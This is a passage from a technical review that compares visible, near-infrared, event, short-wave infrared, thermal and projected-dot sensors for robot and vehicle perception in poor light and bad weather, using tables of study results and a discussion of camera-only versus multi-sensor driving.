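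A third task, structure from motion, builds a three-dimensional model from images taken at many positions. The paper shows an example but gives no score for this task. In the example, NIR images captured a nearby area lit by the lamp, visible images captured a more distant area in ambient light, and the fused images captured both. This fits how steeply the lamp's light weakens with distance. None of these networks steered the robot.

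### The missing navigation test

No published study appears to compare a visible camera with an NIR camera on the same navigation task. The carrot robot in *Enabling 24-hour Agricultural Robotics* drove with a single NIR camera and did not repeat the same rows with a visible camera.

The truck in *Project AutoVision* (2018) used greyscale cameras sensitive to both visible and NIR light for all its localisation and perception, with NIR lamps for the dark. Its colour cameras only produced images for people to view. This design shows that the developers were willing to give up colour, but it isn't evidence that the vehicle drove better without it. *Improving Visual Feature Extraction in Glacial Environments* (2019) found that, in an ice cave on Mount St Helens, NIR was generally better than visible light for picking out image features that a robot could use to track its motion. The researchers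 measured errors in orientation between frames but did not test NIR over a long journey.

*eNavi* (2026) is closer in design. It compares navigation networks for a small robot that follows a person indoors, using different combinations of a colour camera and an event camera in varying light. Repeating the experiment with an NIR camera instead of the event camera would fill much of the gap.

*Cyclops* (2026) tested a pretrained navigation network on two kinds of image from the same lidar, plain images of reflection strength and artificial colour images. The network's planned waypoints differed from a reference path by an average of 0.601 metres with the plain images and 0.140 metres with the coloured ones. Most of the error with plain images apparently came from a mismatch with the network's training, since the lidar was the same. For the same reason, a comparison of sensors could greatly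 underrate an NIR camera if its images were given to a navigation network trained on visible ones.

### Event cameras and the two meanings of "better in the dark"

*Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras* (Sevinc, Wu and Cruz, 2025) compared an event camera with a greyscale camera as the input for steering. Both were part of one instrument on a car, so they recorded the same drives. The researchers collected the events from each 50 milliseconds into a frame and trained the same type of network on each kind of image. They started with about 130,000 frame pairs from day and as many from night, then removed unsuitable ones. One training set was mostly day images, with up to a fifth from night, and the other had the reverse mixture. In a further test, they trained each network on only day or only night images.

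The table gives the root mean square error in degrees of steering-wheel angle.

| Test images | Training images | Event camera | Greyscale camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Mostly day | 11.60 | 16.49 |
| Day | Mostly night | 17.30 | 19.19 |
| Day | Night only | 22.05 | 21.36 |
| Night | Mostly night | 8.10 | 12.55 |
| Night | Mostly day | 11.81 | 18.07 |
| Night | Day only | 20.78 | 21.36 |

The sensor that loses less accuracy when the light changes can still be the less accurate one. In the day test, switching from mostly day to mostly night training raised the event camera's error by 5.7 degrees and the greyscale camera's by 2.7. The greyscale camera's error was higher with both kinds of training, so choosing by the smaller increase alone would have favoured the less accurate sensor. In the night test, the event camera had both the smaller increase and the smaller error. Even with mostly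 day training, it was slightly more accurate at night than the greyscale camera with mostly night training.

Sevinc and colleagues conclude that the event camera's losses are smaller in absolute terms, but this is true only of the night test. When the networks trained on a single kind of light, the event camera lost more than the greyscale camera in both tests, and both sensors did about as badly as a network that always predicts the average steering angle. Adding a small share of night images to the training data cut the event camera's error at night from 20.78 to 11.81 degrees and the greyscale camera's from 21.36 to 18.07. The event camera still needs some examples of the new light, but it seems to need fewer than the greyscale camera.

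The greyscale camera was also a weak baseline. Its average pixel value fell from 160 by day to 14 at night, on a scale of 0 to 255, so a camera with better exposure control or a more sensitive chip might have narrowed the difference. Sevinc and colleagues removed frames recorded below 15 kilometres an hour, which may have favoured the event camera, because it records almost nothing when both it and the scene are still. The test images came from the last part of the same recordings as the training images, and the researchers used test-set scores to choose the best training checkpoint. None of the networks steered a car, and the researchers do not claim that the errors are small enough for use on the road.

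### Short-wave infrared in bad weather

Newer sensors based on quantum dots have lowered the price of short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras. *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with two SWIR cameras and a visible one, pointed at a parked car and a person in a hall that produces artificial fog and rain. The researchers used detectors trained on visible images and did not adapt them to SWIR. The table gives the F1 score for one of these detectors, YOLOv8, after the researchers stretched the contrast of the SWIR images.

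| Camera | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| SWIR, quantum dots | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| SWIR, conventional sensor | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

These scores don't fully support the paper's conclusion that SWIR improves detection in harsh weather. The visible camera did best in rain, and only one SWIR camera beat it in fog, finding 110 of 174 objects instead of 103. With a second detector, Grounded SAM, both SWIR cameras found more objects in fog but also reported far more false ones. The better evidence for SWIR is that both SWIR cameras gave usable results for longer than the visible one as the fog thickened. The fog sequence contains 87 images of one unchanging scene, so even this result may not carry over to a road.

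The group then used RASMD, a 2025 collection of about 100,000 aligned pairs of visible and SWIR driving images. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,513 pairs taken in sun, cloud, rain and snow. They marked an object if it appeared in either image, to avoid favouring one band. Before any further training, RF-DETR, the better of their two detectors, scored an mAP of 0.412 on visible images and 0.272 on SWIR images. After training on images from the matching camera, it scored 0.437 and 0.365. This roughly halved the difference, so about half of SWIR's apparent disadvantage came from the detector's unfamiliarity with SWIR images, not from a lack of information in them.

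The visible camera still did better overall, most clearly under cloud, but the two were about level in snow. For people, the score was 0.352 with visible images and 0.218 with SWIR. A single network trained on both bands scored 0.411 overall with visible images and 0.343 with SWIR, slightly below the specialised networks. It would suit a machine that switches between cameras, but a fault in the network could affect results from both.

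Averages can hide the cases that would justify buying the second camera, so the researchers searched the unlabelled images for pairs in which the outputs of several detectors all indicated that SWIR did better, then checked the candidates by eye. They kept 532 pairs, which showed glare or water droplets on the windscreen, low-contrast objects or distant vehicles. Because the search selected for an advantage in SWIR, these pairs show where it can help but not how often. A similar search for scenes in which only the visible camera succeeded would be just as informative for a buyer. The weather categories include no night driving, so the results don't show how SWIR performs in the dark.

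### Thermal cameras at night and in low sun

Thermal cameras show the clearest advantage over visible cameras in poor light. In *Infrared Vision Systems for Emergency Vehicle Driver Assistance in Low-Visibility Conditions*, Naddaf-Sh, Lee and colleagues (2025) mounted a visible camera and two thermal cameras on a car's roof and drove in five conditions. They cropped the images to the same view and labelled between 400 and 1,500 frames per camera in each condition. The table compares the visible camera with the better thermal one. Recall here counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7.

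| Condition | Visible mAP | Thermal mAP | Visible recall | Thermal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.862 | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.886 |
| Late afternoon, with glare | 0.704 | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.918 |
| Clear night | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.702 | 0.886 |
| Foggy day | 0.858 | 0.711 | 0.532 | 0.700 |
| Foggy night | 0.672 | 0.808 | 0.366 | 0.833 |

In low sun and at night, the thermal camera led on both measures, plausibly because it needs no light source. On foggy days, the two measures rank the cameras differently. The mAP covers all confidence levels, so the visible network may have found most vehicles in fog but given many of them scores below 0.7. A lower threshold could then recover some of the apparent misses, but with more false detections.

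The training also differed, so the comparison is between two complete systems rather than two sensors. The thermal network learned from a large public collection of thermal driving images, while the visible one learned first from general photographs and then from the researchers' own footage. The second thermal camera, which had a built-in detector, had a lower mAP than the first in every condition. It also delayed its output by about 150 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres a second travels three metres.

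In moderate daytime fog, water on the lenses caused more problems than the fog. Thermal cameras normally have to be mounted outside the vehicle because ordinary windscreen glass blocks the heat radiation they record.

Thermal cameras have a longer range at night than active NIR cameras. Li and colleagues cite pedestrian detection ranges of 165 metres for a thermal camera and 59 metres for an active NIR camera. The car in the earlier time budget, travelling at 25 metres a second on a dry road, would have less than 0.3 seconds to react to a pedestrian detected at 59 metres. But an NIR image shows more of the surroundings, such as road markings and signs that are the same temperature as their background. The range figures come from older equipment, and stronger lamps or better chips could extend the NIR range.

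### Flying in darkness by projected dots

A small drone can carry neither a powerful lamp nor a typical lidar, which Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026), in *AsterNav*, put at tens of watts and a few hundred grams. They instead projected a faint pattern of infrared dots and filmed it through a lens with a specially shaped mask. A dot looks sharp at the distance on which the lens is focused and blurred elsewhere, so its blur indicates how far away it is. For an ordinary round opening, the diameter of the blur on the chip is

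s = f² · |Z − Z₀| / (N · (Z₀ − f) · Z)

Here Z is the distance to the dot, Z₀ the distance in focus, f the focal length and N the lens's f-number. With the study's lens (f = 16 millimetres, N = 1.4) focused at 0.5 metres, the blur is 0.19 millimetres at one metre, 0.28 at two and 0.31 at three. The blur hardly changes beyond two metres, so the method has a short range. The mask gives the blur a pattern that varies more clearly with distance than a plain disc does.

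A network trained on 100,000 synthetic images converted the dots into distances 20 times a second on the drone's own computer. The average error was 0.17 metres within a range of two metres. The drone completed 43 of 45 flights through a dark forest and two indoor courses without hitting an obstacle. The courses included matt black boxes and a rope six millimetres thick. Two failures in 45 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. The drone also completed all five further flights at up to 3.5 metres a second. At that speed, a range of two metres leaves less than 0.6 seconds before impact.

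This is closed-loop evidence, which most of the other studies lack, but no drone with a different sensor flew the same courses. The method suits slow robots in the dark. In sunlight the dots would almost certainly be too faint, and a car at normal speeds could not stop within two metres.

### The options side by side

In the table, M marks a measured result, and I marks an inference from the sensor's design or from related results. A measured result applies only to the test that produced it, and scores from different rows are not comparable.

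| Sensor | Daylight | Darkness | Glare | Range | Colour | Training data | Added hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Ahead of SWIR overall (M) | Recall 0.70 on clear nights (M) | mAP falls from 0.86 to 0.70 (M) | Limited by headlamps at night (I) | Yes (I) | Plentiful (I) | None (I) |
| NIR with lamp | No consistent gain over colour on farmland, without a lamp (M) | Steered a robot for 96 m (M) | Similar problems to visible (I) | Pedestrians at 59 m (M) | No (I) | Scarce (I) | Camera and lamp (I) |
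| Visible and NIR fused | No consistent gain on farmland (M) | Probably better than visible alone (I) | Both bands can saturate (I) | Lamp helps nearby, ambient light farther away (M) | Yes (I) | Networks for visible images can work unchanged (M) | Prism or second camera, lamp (I) |
| Event | Lower steering error than greyscale (M) | Lower steering error than greyscale (M) | Probably robust (I) | Depends on lens and resolution (I) | Usually none (I) | Needs some examples of each light (M) | Event camera (I) |
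| SWIR | mAP 0.37, visible 0.44 (M) | Needs a lamp where there is little SWIR light (I) | Better in selected scenes (M) | Better in selected scenes (M) | No (I) | Further training halves the gap (M) | Costly camera and special lens (I) |
| Thermal | Lower mAP, higher recall (M) | Recall 0.89 on clear nights (M) | mAP 0.89, visible 0.70 (M) | Pedestrians at 165 m (M) | No (I) | Less than for visible (I) | Camera outside the windscreen (I) |
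| Projected dots | Too faint in sun (I) | 43 of 45 flights (M) | Poor (I) | About 2 m (M) | No (I) | Synthetic images sufficed (M) | Projector and lens mask (I) |

The measured evidence is strongest for pairing a thermal camera with a visible one on a car that has to drive at speed on dark roads. NIR is a reasonable choice for a slow robot that stays close to the objects its lamp lights, but the case for using it in daylight is weak. No sensor in the table fully replaces the visible camera, because some tasks, such as reading traffic lights, need colour.

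### Cameras alone or more sensors

Tesla's driving system relies on visible-light cameras alone, while other developers add lidar, radar or infrared. The dispute over whether visible-light cameras are enough is usually about lidar and radar, but the same arguments apply to adding a near-infrared camera.

One argument for using cameras alone is that every added sensor increases cost and complexity. Each needs power, mounting, calibration, cleaning and its own labelled images. Naddaf-Sh and colleagues attribute the rarity of lidar in current driver-assistance systems mainly to its cost and the difficulty of integrating it. Readings from two sensors can also conflict, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. The poor detection score with YCrCb fusion shows that added data can make perception worse. Better software may recover some of the lost performance without new hardware,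 as relighting did for the simulated racing car.

Suppose that each of two sensors misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1 per cent of empty frames, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the errors that result from three rules for handling conflicting signals.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False pedestrians in empty frames |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 5% | 1% |
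| Accept a report from either | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Accept only what both report | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Neither two-sensor rule reduces both misses and needless braking. Accepting either sensor's report nearly doubles the needless braking, and requiring both reports nearly doubles the misses. Supporters of using cameras alone are therefore right that a second sensor doesn't automatically make a vehicle safer.

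But removing the second sensor doesn't remove the errors that caused the conflict. The remaining camera still misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, and the system has lost one way to detect those misses. Instead of simply accepting or rejecting a report, a planner can slow down when the sensors disagree and brake hard only when they agree. Learned fusion can also do better than a fixed rule, because it can give each sensor more weight where its image is clear. Kim and Baek's best method had a higher detection score than either band alone.

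The other argument for more sensors is that software cannot recover light that never reached the chip or detail lost to saturation. This is a reason to choose a sensor that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the visible camera, such as a thermal camera or a radar.

Some added sensors also bring new weaknesses. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) shows that invisible infrared light can mislead a camera that admits NIR. The infrared-cut filter it proposes as a defence would also remove the NIR image.

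The case for a second camera depends largely on the operational design domain. Little measured evidence supports adding one to a farm robot that works only on clear days. A delivery robot that can stop and wait for better light may also manage without one. The tow trucks and snowploughs in the thermal study have to drive when visibility is worst, so they cannot wait for it to improve.
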